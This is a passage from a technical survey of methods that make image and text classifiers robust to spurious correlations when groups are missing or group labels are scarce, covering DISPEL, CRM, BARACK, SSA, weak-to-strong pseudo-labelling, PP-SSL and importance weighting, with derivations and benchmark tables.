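
The methods described so far need at least one example of every group, but sometimes a group has none. In ImageNet, many photographs of lighters show a flame and others do not, but flames are rare in almost all of the other 999 classes, so there are hardly any images of spoons or dogs next to a flame. Even if a developer balanced the lighters, flames would still occur almost only with lighters and remain good evidence for that class. Mixing within classes does not help either, because there are no spoon images with flames to mix with the other spoon images.

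### The changed procedure

Xue and colleagues handle this case by dropping the rule that both examples in a mix must have the same class. The "balanced set" then contains only one group, the examples with the attribute, which we can call donors. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Each example $x$ chosen from the large set is mixed with a random donor $x'$, which has weight $s$, and $x$ keeps its own class label.

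An image of a spoon mixed with an image of a flaming lighter is still labelled "spoon". Lighter images are also mixed with donor images, so a faint flame becomes equally common in every class and no longer predicts any of them. Averaging the labels too, as mixup does, would preserve the link between flames and lighters.

The mixing weight $s$ has to be low, because above one half the mix would come mostly from the lighter image but be labelled "spoon". In the ImageNet experiments, Xue and colleagues set $s$ to 0.1 for flames and 0.05 for dog collars, and mixed 40% of the images.

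### Why removing the attribute from the data is not enough

A simpler idea is to continue training the model on images without flames. Proposition 4.2 in the DISPEL paper shows why this can fail. Take a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ for two classes, $y = 1$ (lighter) and $y = -1$. The first entry of $x$ is the core feature, which is $y$ plus noise. The second is 1 if there is a flame and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent on the squared loss changes the flame weight $w_2$ in proportion to

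$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_{i,2}$$

Without flames in the data, every $x_{i,2}$ is zero, so the sum is zero and $w_2$ keeps its pre-trained value however long training lasts. The model may do very well on the new data and still call a spoon beside a flame a lighter. The proposition assumes no penalty on large weights, since a penalty would slowly shrink $w_2$ even without flames.

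Theorem 4.3 states that $w_2$ goes to zero if the developer mixes every example with a flaming lighter ($\alpha = 1$). The flame entry is then $s$ in every example of both classes, so it contains no information about the class. This intuition is right, but the proof has a gap. It finds the best weights by inverting a matrix that has no inverse, because its third row is $s$ times its first.

This happens because a flame entry that never varies acts like the constant $b$. Only the sum $b + s w_2$ affects the predictions on the mixed data, so many combinations of $b$ and $w_2$ fit equally well. Each step of gradient descent changes $w_2$ by $s$ times as much as it changes $b$, so most of the adjustment goes into $b$. If the core feature has no noise and training starts from $w_2 = 1$ and $b = 0$, the flame weight ends at 0.98 for $s = 0.1$ and at 0.40 for $s = 0.5$. The theorem holds again if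 we add a small penalty on the weights but not on $b$. Moving the contribution of $w_2$ into $b$ then leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the best $w_2$ is exactly zero.

### The donor's class comes along

Because the donors are lighters, mixing adds some of the metal case and the spark wheel to a spoon along with the flame, all under the label "spoon". The linear model shows the effect this can have when the developer mixes only some of the examples, as in the ImageNet experiments.

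A donor has a core feature of about 1 and a flame entry of 1, so it adds about $s(w_1 + w_2)$ to the score of a mixed example. Donors are equally common in both classes, so this addition is no help in predicting the class, and the squared loss is lowest when it is zero:

$$w_2 = -w_1$$

The flame weight becomes negative because the model uses the flame to discount some of the lighter features. A spoon with a flame gets an average score of $-2w_1$, which is well on the correct side of the boundary. A lighter with a flame gets $w_1 - w_1 = 0$, which is on the boundary, so the model would misclassify about half of these lighters.

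*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes the same reversal theoretically in a related model. A classifier's worst groups are those absent from training if it gives the spurious direction a positive weight, as it typically does after ordinary training, and those present in training if the weight is negative.

Mixing every example avoids the negative weight if there is a penalty, but it moves the decision threshold on the core feature from 0 to $s$, because the constant $b$ offsets the donors' lighter features. The model therefore predicts "lighter" somewhat too rarely, with or without a flame.

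### Tigers and tulips

Xue and colleagues tested the general idea on a small network, ResNet-18, using four classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs. They first trained the network to separate tigers and tulips from leopards and tractors. The new task was to tell tigers from leopards, and they wanted the network to forget what it had learned about tulips.

They continued training on the tiger and leopard images. With probability $\alpha$, they replaced the right half of each image with the right half of a random tulip image. Without tulips ($\alpha = 0$), the network still put about 80% of tulip images in their old class after 400 epochs (passes through the data). With tulips in both classes, this accuracy fell to that of random guessing, and it fell faster for higher $\alpha$. Accuracy on tractors, which did not appear in the new data, stayed relatively high. Swapping the roles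 of tulips and tractors gave the same pattern.

This is good evidence that networks behave roughly as Proposition 4.2 predicts, and that an attribute must appear in every class before a network unlearns it. It does not test the donor problem, because the half tulips contain no part of a tiger.

### Comments with a missing group

A more realistic test used CivilComments, divided into four groups by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. Xue and colleagues removed all non-toxic comments mentioning Black people from the training set. The resulting ERM model correctly classified 97.2% of the toxic comments mentioning Black people, but only about 17% of the non-toxic ones.

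DISPEL used 100 toxic comments mentioning Black people as donors and the entire remaining training set as the large dataset. DFR retrained the last layer on 3,111 comments from each of the three available groups.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.9 | 90.7 |
| GroupDRO | 18.4 | 90.0 |
| DFR | 18.2 | 90.2 |
| Large set without mixing | 21.8 | 91.0 |
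| Donors only | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| DISPEL | 62.8 | 91.6 |

GroupDRO cannot reduce the loss of a group that has no examples. DFR balanced three groups, but every comment in them that mentioned Black people was toxic. Training on the donors alone made the model classify nearly every comment as toxic. Only mixing gave the model non-toxic examples with the missing attribute, and the gain of about 45 points is far too large to be due to chance.

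The donor problem could have been serious here because the donors bring toxic language into the non-toxic class. Average accuracy rose slightly, so performance did not get worse overall. But accuracy on toxic comments mentioning Black people may have fallen from 97.2% to as low as 62.8%, the lowest value consistent with the published results.

Xue and colleagues may also have used the missing group for tuning. They describe removing it only from the training set, and the validation set they used in their other CivilComments experiments contains it. A developer who had no comments in that group could not tune this way.

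### Lighters and ridgebacks

The ImageNet experiments started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on slightly altered images to resist attempts to fool it. The model relied on flames to recognise lighters and on collars to recognise Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed. Retraining only the last layer would have cut its accuracy on altered images from 35.2% to between 23% and 25%. Xue and colleagues therefore mixed the input images and fine-tuned the whole network adversarially for five epochs.

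They used Barlow, a tool for finding the features behind a model's errors, to identify 432 lighter images that probably contain flames. They removed these from the data, drew 200 of the remaining images from each class as the large set, and used 180 of the 432 as donors. There were only 24 donors for ridgebacks. In this comparison, DFR means fine-tuning on 200 images from each available group. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

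| Group | Pre-trained | Large set without mixing | DFR | DISPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighters without flames | 13.9 | 26.4 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Lighters with flames | 76.9 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 61.2 |
| Ridgebacks without collars | 27.4 | 23.5 | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| Ridgebacks with collars | 70.2 | 66.8 | 41.0 | 72.0 |

DISPEL more than doubled accuracy on lighters without flames, but fine-tuning without mixing already gave 12.5 points of the 16.4-point gain. The result for ridgebacks is stronger evidence for mixing, because accuracy on dogs without collars fell when Xue and colleagues fine-tuned without it. Barlow's visualisations also support mixing. After fine-tuning without donors, a missing flame was still the main feature behind the errors on lighters, along with other attributes. After DISPEL, the main feature no longer looked like a flame.

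Accuracy on lighters with flames fell 15.7 points under DISPEL, the kind of damage the linear model predicts. But it fell 33.3 points without mixing, so donors cannot be the main cause. Even DFR, which trained on flaming lighters, reached only 45.1%. Part of the drop probably comes from fine-tuning, since Xue and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet's training images, which the pre-trained model had already trained on many times. Accuracy on ridgebacks with collars rose slightly, and accuracy on altered images over all classes barely changed (35.5% versus 35.4%). At mixing weights of 0.05 and 0.1, the donors' own class features evidently did little harm.

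These experiments do not cover higher weights or the missing group. Xue and colleagues assumed that no other class contains flames, which they acknowledge is not quite true (ImageNet has classes for candles and torches). They therefore measured accuracy only on lighters and did not check whether the model still mistakes other objects near a flame for lighters. MixPro mixes only within classes, so the evidence for cross-class mixing is limited to these few experiments.

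### Cancelling the donor's class

One way to avoid the donor problem would be to subtract a lighter without a flame:

$$\tilde x = x + s\,(x'_{\text{flame}} - x'_{\text{no flame}})$$

The lighter features cancel on average, leaving only the flame. In the linear model, this brings $w_2$ to zero instead of $-w_1$, even when the developer mixes only some examples. Xue and colleagues did not try this, but two later methods rely on similar comparisons.

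Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that class and attribute each make a separate contribution to how likely an image is. They write the probability of an image $x$ with class $y$ and attribute $a$ as

$$p(x\mid y,a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)\big)$$

where the "energies" $E_1$ and $E_2$ are low for images that fit the class or attribute, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The energy of a missing group then follows from the other three. For waterbirds on land, it is the energy of waterbirds on water, minus that of landbirds on water, plus that of landbirds on land.

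Their method, CRM, first trains a network to predict class and attribute together, using one score for each class and one for each attribute value. It then gives all groups equal prior probability, including the missing one, and calculates a new constant for each group from the training data. It predicts the class by summing the group probabilities over the attribute values.

Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from both the training and validation data, which is stricter than removing it from the training data alone. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the choice of missing group.

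| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | CRM | CRM, no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 70.0 |

CRM needs the new constants, since it reached only 55.7% on Waterbirds without them. A simpler method that adjusts scores for group frequencies came close to CRM on Waterbirds, with 77.3%, but reached only 57.4% on CelebA. The CivilComments results are not comparable with DISPEL's 62.8%, because this version of the dataset has 16 groups and ERM already scores much higher on it. CRM also needs attribute labels for all the training data, whereas DISPEL needed 100 labelled comments.

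*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of examples that differ only in the attribute, such as a portrait and a copy in which an image editor has changed the person's gender. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step first makes the network's class scores more similar within pairs, then takes an ordinary step on the main task. If the predictions differ within too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary step so that the correction dominates. Both members of a pair have the same class, so no features from a donor class can leak in. The difficulty is in making the pairs, because if the editor changes the hair along with the gender, the network will learn to ignore hair.

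### When both minority groups are missing

The problem is harder if every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. CRM's calculation fails because it needs three of the four groups. Donors do not help either, since every land background comes with a landbird. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that one could rename the two classes "water" and "land" without changing any label. The developer therefore has to specify whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds, because the labels fit both.

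The SupER method uses a single word, "bird", as guidance. CLIP, a model that links images and text, marks the parts of each image that match the word. SupER trains a network to separate features of those parts from features of the rest, then classifies using only the bird features. Training requires no group labels.

On this version of Waterbirds, SupER's worst-group accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 46.4% for ERM, 48.2% for DFR and 56.5% for GroupDRO. A model trained and tested on images with the backgrounds cut out reached 83.0%, so SupER removed most of the background's influence. On the usual Waterbirds data, SupER reached 84.4%, below DFR's 89.7%, so it is mainly useful when groups are missing. The word also has to be specific, since replacing "dog" with "animal" on a dataset of dog breeds lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average. SupER would probably do less well with a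 collar, which CLIP may count as part of the dog, and there is no obvious way to apply it to mentions of an identity in comments.

Missing groups are a problem for validation as well as training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small group-labelled validation set to weight the training examples, and describes validation sets that lack entire groups as an open challenge. A developer could photograph a few dozen examples of the missing group, or make them by editing existing images, and keep them for testing. Without such examples, the developer can't tell whether any of these methods has worked on that group.

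## Predicting the labels that the large set lacks

If a developer knew the group of every example in the large set, they could train on it with GroupDRO to minimise the worst group's loss. A model trained on the balanced set can predict the missing groups, and GroupDRO can then use these pseudo-labels in place of the true ones. This works well even when many of the pseudo-labels for the rarest group are wrong. If the class labels are missing too, the evidence that pseudo-labelling works is much weaker.

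### BARACK: a group classifier trained on a few labels

The basic method comes from Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, and has four steps:

1. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet and train it to predict groups, using only the group-labelled examples. This step already uses GroupDRO, so that the network learns to recognise every group.
2. Restrict its output to the groups of the known class. A waterbird can only be a waterbird on water or a waterbird on land, so the scores for the two landbird groups are ignored.
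3. Predict the most likely group for every other training example, and keep the true label wherever there is one.
4. Train a new network to predict the class, using GroupDRO with these groups.

With the second step, the network only has to recognise the background. Omitting this step lowered worst-group accuracy on all four datasets that Sohoni and colleagues tried, often by 10 points or more.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Labelled only" means GroupDRO trained on the group-labelled examples alone. Every row except the last used an equal number of additional labels for tuning, so 32 per group means 256 group labels in total.

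| Labels per group | Waterbirds, labelled only | Waterbirds, BARACK | CelebA, labelled only | CelebA, BARACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 56.9 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| 32 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| 64 | – | – | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| All | 90.9 | – | 89.3 | – |

On Waterbirds, the gap between BARACK and training with full group labels shrank from 7.9 points to 1.3 as the number of labels grew. But 32 labels per group cover more than half of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training data, so BARACK had to predict the group of only 24 of them. CelebA is a better test, because even 64 labels per group cover under 5% of the blond men. With 64, the gap was still 5.0 points, only 3.2 points smaller than with an eighth as many labels.

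DISPEL did better on CelebA with ten examples per group (86.6%), but it had far more group labels for tuning.

Like DFR, BARACK benefits from ImageNet weights on Waterbirds. Sohoni and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights from a network trained, without class labels, to predict how far an image had been rotated. With 32 labels per group, BARACK reached 73.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.6% for GroupDRO with all labels. Randomly cropping, flipping and rotating the training images raised BARACK to 83.0% and GroupDRO to 85.1%.

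### Why wrong group labels do so little harm

With 32 labels per group, the group classifier correctly classified 93.1% of Waterbirds images on average and 91.5% in its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 89.4% and 85.9%. Even at these accuracies, the majority groups are so large that their misclassified images can outnumber the images in a minority group.

If the classifier is right for 93% of each Waterbirds group, it correctly labels 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it also gives that label to 74 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. About 59% of the examples it assigns to the smaller group are therefore mislabeled.

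GroupDRO can still use such a group, because 41% of its birds are on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. If the mistakes are random within each true group, the loss on the predicted group is

$$0.41\,L_{\text{land}} + 0.59\,L_{\text{water}}$$

where $L_{\text{land}}$ and $L_{\text{water}}$ are the average losses on waterbirds with each background. A model that relies on the background already has a low $L_{\text{water}}$, so GroupDRO can reduce the total much further only by improving on waterbirds on land.

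Mistakes that are not random could do more harm. For example, if the classifier mislabelled exactly the waterbirds on land that are hardest to recognise, they would end up among a thousand easy images and have little influence. To test for this, Sohoni and colleagues changed some of the true group labels at random, making the same number of each kind of mistake as BARACK had made. In most settings, GroupDRO did about as well with these labels as with BARACK's. The main exception was a dataset of handwritten digits, where BARACK did worse than the random version when there were few labels.

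Systematic mistakes in filled-in group labels can do real damage, as a cruder way of predicting them shows. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) compress a training set into a few synthetic images per class while trying to treat all groups equally. In one experiment, they hid some group labels, clustered the images by their raw pixels, and gave each unlabelled image the most common known group label in its cluster.

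One of their datasets has colour and greyscale images as its two groups. With all labels known, the largest accuracy gap between groups of the same class was 20.2 points. It rose to 43.5 points when 75% of the labels were known, although at most a quarter of the labels could then be wrong. Making 20% of the labels wrong at random raised it only to 31.5. (With half of the labels wrong at random, they contain no information about two groups, yet the gap was 37.0 points, compared with 56.3 for a method that ignores groups. Something other than the group labels must therefore explain part of the improvement.)

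### What the bound guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues also prove an upper bound on BARACK's excess worst-group risk, which is how much higher its worst-group loss is than that of the best possible model. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

where $r$ is the highest error rate of the group classifier in any group, $q$ is the rarest group's share of the data and $n$ is the number of training examples.

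The first term comes from examples assigned to the wrong group. The classifier correctly assigns at least a fraction $(1-r)q$ of the data to the rarest group, but it may also wrongly assign a fraction as large as $r(1-q)$ to that group. The ratio of wrong to correct members is therefore at most about $r/q$ when both $r$ and $q$ are small. The second term is the usual sampling error for a group with about $qn$ examples.

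For Waterbirds, $q$ is 1.17%, so $r/q$ is already about 0.85 when the group classifier's error is 1%. The squared loss in the proof is never more than 1, so a bound of this size rules out very little. At the measured error of 8.5%, $r/q$ is about 7.3 and the bound rules out nothing. The bound's second term is only 0.13.

The bound is so loose partly because it allows for mistakes from every other group, while BARACK can confuse only groups of the same class. With an error of 1% in each group, the predicted group of waterbirds on land would contain about 55 correct images and 11 wrong ones, so only 16% of it would be wrong.

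The corresponding bound for GroupDRO trained only on the $m$ group-labelled examples is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}}$$

Here $qm$ is the expected number of labelled examples from the rarest group. In a balanced set, the number per group replaces $qm$, so 32 per group gives about 0.18. Replacing $r$ with the error that $m$ randomly drawn labels can guarantee turns BARACK's bound into $1/(q\sqrt m)$, which is weaker than the bound for the labelled examples alone by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$, or about 9 on Waterbirds. BARACK still did better than training on the labelled examples alone in every comparison in the table, even though, judging by these bounds, a developer should ignore the large set.

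A further result assumes that the group classifier's mistakes are random within each true group. BARACK's worst-group loss is then no higher than that of ERM, apart from sampling error. (The proof treats the wrong members of a predicted group as a random sample of all other groups. This is not true of BARACK when there are four groups, because all the wrong members have the same class.)

Sohoni and colleagues also consider groups that no classifier could tell apart perfectly. For these, they suggest sampling each pseudo-label from the classifier's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely group. If the probabilities are exactly right, the predicted groups have the same distribution as the true ones, even though many individual labels are wrong.

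A classifier trained on a balanced set needs a correction before a developer can use it to predict the large set's group labels. It treats land and water as equally likely for a waterbird, but only 5% of waterbirds in the Waterbirds training data are on land. If it gives a waterbird image a 50% chance of land, the corrected probability should be about 5%.

### SSA: using the unlabelled examples to train the predictor

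*Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA) also predicts the missing labels and then trains with GroupDRO, but it uses the large set to train the predictor as well. The predictor outputs the attribute $a$, which gives the group when combined with the known class. For a labelled example, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy (CE) between the predicted probabilities $\hat p(\cdot\mid x)$ and the true attribute. For an example without a group label, the loss is

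$$\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_a \hat p(a\mid x) \ge \tau\Big\}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\,\hat a(x)\big)$$

where $\hat a(x)$ is the predictor's own best guess. The predictor thus treats its guess as correct once its confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$, and ignores the example until then.

A single confidence threshold favours the majority groups, because the predictor becomes confident about them sooner. SSA therefore fixes the threshold only for the rarest group and counts how many of its examples pass. It then sets the other thresholds so that about the same number pass in every group.

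On CelebA with 993 group labels, about 45,900 non-blond women and 700 blond men passed a single threshold. With separate thresholds, training used about 500 to 720 examples from each group. The predictor's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.7% on blond men but fell from 92.2% to 83.3% on non-blond women. SSA trains on one part of the large set and predicts labels for another, repeating this until every example has a pseudo-label.

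SSA takes all its group labels from the validation set and uses them both to train the predictor and to tune. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different shares of these labels. Testing on CivilComments uses 16 groups here, but the predictor only has to predict whether a comment mentions any identity.

| Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
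| 20% | 88.9 | 88.9 | – | – |
| 10% | 88.9 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 5% | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| All training and validation labels (GroupDRO) | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

With 5% of the validation labels, SSA scored about two points lower than training with full labels on the image datasets and matched it on the text datasets. With the whole validation set, SSA led by 1.3 points on CelebA, but that is a difference of only about two test images, so it isn't evidence that pseudo-labels are better than true ones.

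The Waterbirds results are probably better than a real application would achieve, because the dataset's validation set is unusually balanced. A random sample of 60 validation images includes about seven waterbirds on land, compared with fewer than one in a sample of the same size from the training set.

On CelebA, the 5% sample contained only eight blond men, and SSA trained its predictor on four of them. SSA still reached 86.7%, compared with 81.1% for BARACK with 16 blond men, but it had over 15 times as many labels in total. An annotator who searched each class separately could find BARACK's 64 examples by inspecting a little over 300 images, about a third as many as SSA's random sample requires.

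An experiment by Sohoni and colleagues isolates the benefit of the unlabelled examples better. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which airplanes are rare and the task is to separate animals from vehicles. With eight labels per group, training the group classifier on the unlabelled images as well raised its worst-group accuracy from 42.9% to 83.7%, and the final model's from 90.4% to 94.0%. A developer whose group classifier is poor should therefore try training it on the unlabelled examples too before paying for more labels.

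### When the class labels are missing too

Without class labels, a developer has to predict both the class and the attribute, and the errors compound. Suppose each prediction is right 93% of the time and the two kinds of mistake are independent. In the Waterbirds training data, about 346 images would then be labeled as waterbirds on land, but only 48 of those labels would be correct. Most of the other images would be landbirds on land misclassified as waterbirds.

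The usual approach is to predict only the class. A teacher model trained on the small labelled set predicts a class for each unlabelled example, and a student model trains on these predictions. In weak-to-strong training, the student starts from a better pre-trained network than the teacher's and can become more accurate than the teacher.

Whether this still happens with unbalanced groups is the subject of Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They analyse a linear regression model in which the minority group makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the labelled data and $\eta_u$ of the unlabelled data. In the simplest case, the two networks represent the groups in unrelated ways and there are plenty of unlabelled examples. On test data with a minority share $\eta_t$, the errors are then proportional to

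$$\text{teacher: } k + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 D \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 D$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's embeddings. The number $k$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the groups. The student's advantage comes from replacing $k$ with 1, but its error grows with the squared difference between the two minority shares.

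With a balanced labelled set ($\eta_\ell = 0.5$) and an unlabelled set as skewed as Waterbirds ($\eta_u = 0.05$), the student's second term is about $0.2D$. The teacher has no such term on a balanced test set, so the student does better there only if $D$ is less than about $5(k-1)$. On the minority group alone, the student always does better than the teacher in this model, but by $0.2D$ less than with balanced unlabelled data.

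However, the theory leaves out an important part of the problem, which is that real networks can learn the background as a shortcut. In the theory, both models can represent the correct answer exactly, and all their errors come from noise in the original labels. Without that noise, neither would make any errors, no matter how unbalanced the groups were. The experiments are more informative because they use real networks.

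Liu and colleagues used five pre-trained image networks in ten teacher–student pairs and trained only the last layers. They kept the labelled data balanced and increased the minority share of the unlabelled data. On Waterbirds, in all ten pairs, the student improved more on its teacher's worst-group accuracy when the minority share was highest than when it was zero. The same was true of nine pairs on bFFHQ and all ten on BG-COCO, a set of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

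When the labelled data were as skewed as the original training set, balancing the unlabelled data instead reduced the gain in worst-group accuracy for seven or eight of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset. This is probably because a biased teacher mislabels many minority examples, so including more minority examples gives the student more wrong labels.

Pseudo-labelling is therefore poorly suited to combining a balanced labelled set with an unbalanced unlabelled one. Even if the teacher labels every image correctly, the background still predicts the class in 95% of the student's training data. This doesn't mean that the developer should collect a skewed labelled set instead, because a student can improve a lot on a biased teacher and still have poor worst-group accuracy. It would be better to look for unlabelled data with a weaker spurious correlation, and to use group-labelled examples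 to check that the student beats its teacher.

### Retraining on confident examples

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the student a second time, on only the unlabelled examples about which it is most confident. They also replace cross-entropy with a generalised version,

$$\frac{1-p^{\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log p$, which has no upper limit. If the student gives a pseudo-label a probability of only 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but with $\gamma = 0.7$ it is 1.4. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore have less influence.

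With balanced labelled data and skewed unlabelled data, the second round raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 10.1% on Waterbirds, 4.1% on bFFHQ and 11.8% on BG-COCO. These are relative improvements over the student's first round, so they don't show how often the final student beat its teacher. On Waterbirds, the generalised loss contributed 5.2 percentage points and selecting confident examples contributed 3.6, each measured by removing that component and keeping the other.

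It is less clear why the selection helps in this case. Liu and colleagues argue that confident examples are those in which all relevant features are clearly visible, so the student does not rely too much on any one of them. But they examined the selected examples only in the opposite case, where the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, and nearly all of the selected examples came from the majority groups. If the same happened with skewed unlabelled data, the selection would make the imbalance worse. Their labelled sets were also large, with 1,000 to 3,000 images in the results they plot for balanced labels, compared with a few dozen in the smallest balanced sets.

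### Correcting the pseudo-labels with the labelled examples

The methods so far either treat pseudo-labels as true or only limit the effect of wrong ones. Another approach estimates the effect of the errors and subtracts it. To make this estimate, the developer runs the teacher on the labelled examples and compares its predictions with the true classes.

Suppose a teacher predicts that 30% of 10,000 unlabelled comments are toxic. On 100 labelled comments, it predicts 32%, but the true share is 25%. Subtracting this 7-point overestimate from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23% for the unlabelled comments.

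Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, apply this correction at every training step. They compute three gradients, each of which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and combine them:

$$g = g_{\text{true}} + \lambda\,\big(g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{large}} - g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{small}}\big)$$

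The first gradient uses the labelled examples with their true classes. The other two use the teacher's predictions, one on the unlabelled examples and one on the labelled ones. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the difference in brackets averages to zero. Wrong pseudo-labels then add noise to the gradient but do not bias it, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the quality of the teacher. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled examples, an upper bound on the noise is lowest at

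$$\lambda^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient for a single labelled example and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error that a pseudo-label introduces. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples and $\sigma_e^2$ a quarter of $\sigma^2$, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.79, and the bound is about a fifth of its value without pseudo-labels. For a very poor teacher, $\lambda^*$ is close to zero.

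A developer does not know these variances in advance, so the method, PP-SSL, adjusts $\lambda$ after every step to make the combined gradient shorter. This reduces the gradient's noise as long as its average is correct. In simulations with 20 labelled examples, the resulting models were practically as accurate as those trained with the best fixed $\lambda$.

Shoham and colleagues tested PP-SSL on CIFAR-10 images after corrupting the photographs of dogs, cats and deer. They trained the teacher on 5,000 clean images, then trained new last layers with 4,500 labelled and 40,500 unlabelled images. The table shows accuracy on the three corrupted classes at the strongest level of corruption. PPI++ is an earlier method with the same correction but a different way of choosing $\lambda$. (The paper's table calls the corrupted classes Group A, while its text calls them Group B. Only the table's naming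 fits the overall accuracies.)

| Corruption | Teacher | Labelled only | Uncorrected pseudo-labels | PPI++ | PP-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 64.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| Saturation | 51.1 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Shot noise | 51.9 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Spatter | 12.6 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| Speckle noise | 48.1 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 62.3 | 65.8 |

PP-SSL performed best on the corrupted classes every time. On the seven clean classes, it was within 0.6 points of training on the labelled images alone. Uncorrected pseudo-labels made almost no difference.

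The gain on spattered images is too large for the theory to explain. A teacher that is right 12.6% of the time should be of little use, yet PP-SSL beat training on the labelled images alone by 44 points. The model trained only on labelled images was barely better than the teacher, so it may have needed more training. Shoham and colleagues report that PP-SSL converged faster than the other methods, which would give it an advantage when all train for the same number of epochs.

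A balanced labelled set breaks the method's main assumption because its group proportions differ from those of the large set, so the difference in brackets no longer averages to zero. With a perfect teacher and $\lambda = 1$, the two gradients from the labelled set cancel. This leaves the gradient of ordinary training on the large set, which makes the model rely on the background again. The automatic tuning can't prevent this because it assumes that the average gradient is correct for every $\lambda$.

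Shoham and colleagues suggest extending the method to different distributions by reweighting the examples. Here, the unlabelled images would need weights that give each group the same total influence. To calculate those weights, the developer would also have to predict the groups, which is error-prone when the classes are unknown.

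## Using the balanced set to weight the large set

A developer can also use group-labelled examples to set the loss weight of each example in the large set. The model then trains only on the large set, and the developer doesn't need to predict the missing groups. A waterbird in a forest might count thirty times as much as a waterbird on a lake, even though nobody has recorded either background.

This creates two nested problems, training the model with given weights and finding the weights that give the best model:

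$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g}\; L_g\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ in the large set, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on that example, and $L_g$ is its average loss on the group-labelled examples of group $g$. Retraining the model for each choice of weights would take far too long, so practical methods need a shortcut.

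### Why equal group weights are not always best

The obvious choice is to give every group the same total weight. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, show that this is often too much for a small group, because the model then depends heavily on a few examples. They analyse a linear regression with two groups that differ only by a constant $\Delta$. If the minority has a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data, its best share of the total weight is approximately

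$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $k$ the number of fitted coefficients and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise.

Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data, and the model has 50 coefficients and $\Delta=\sigma$. The minority should then get 27% of the weight with 1,000 training examples and 46% with 10,000. Compared with unweighted training, giving the minority half the weight makes the error due to noise more than five times as large, while giving it 27% makes that error about twice as large.

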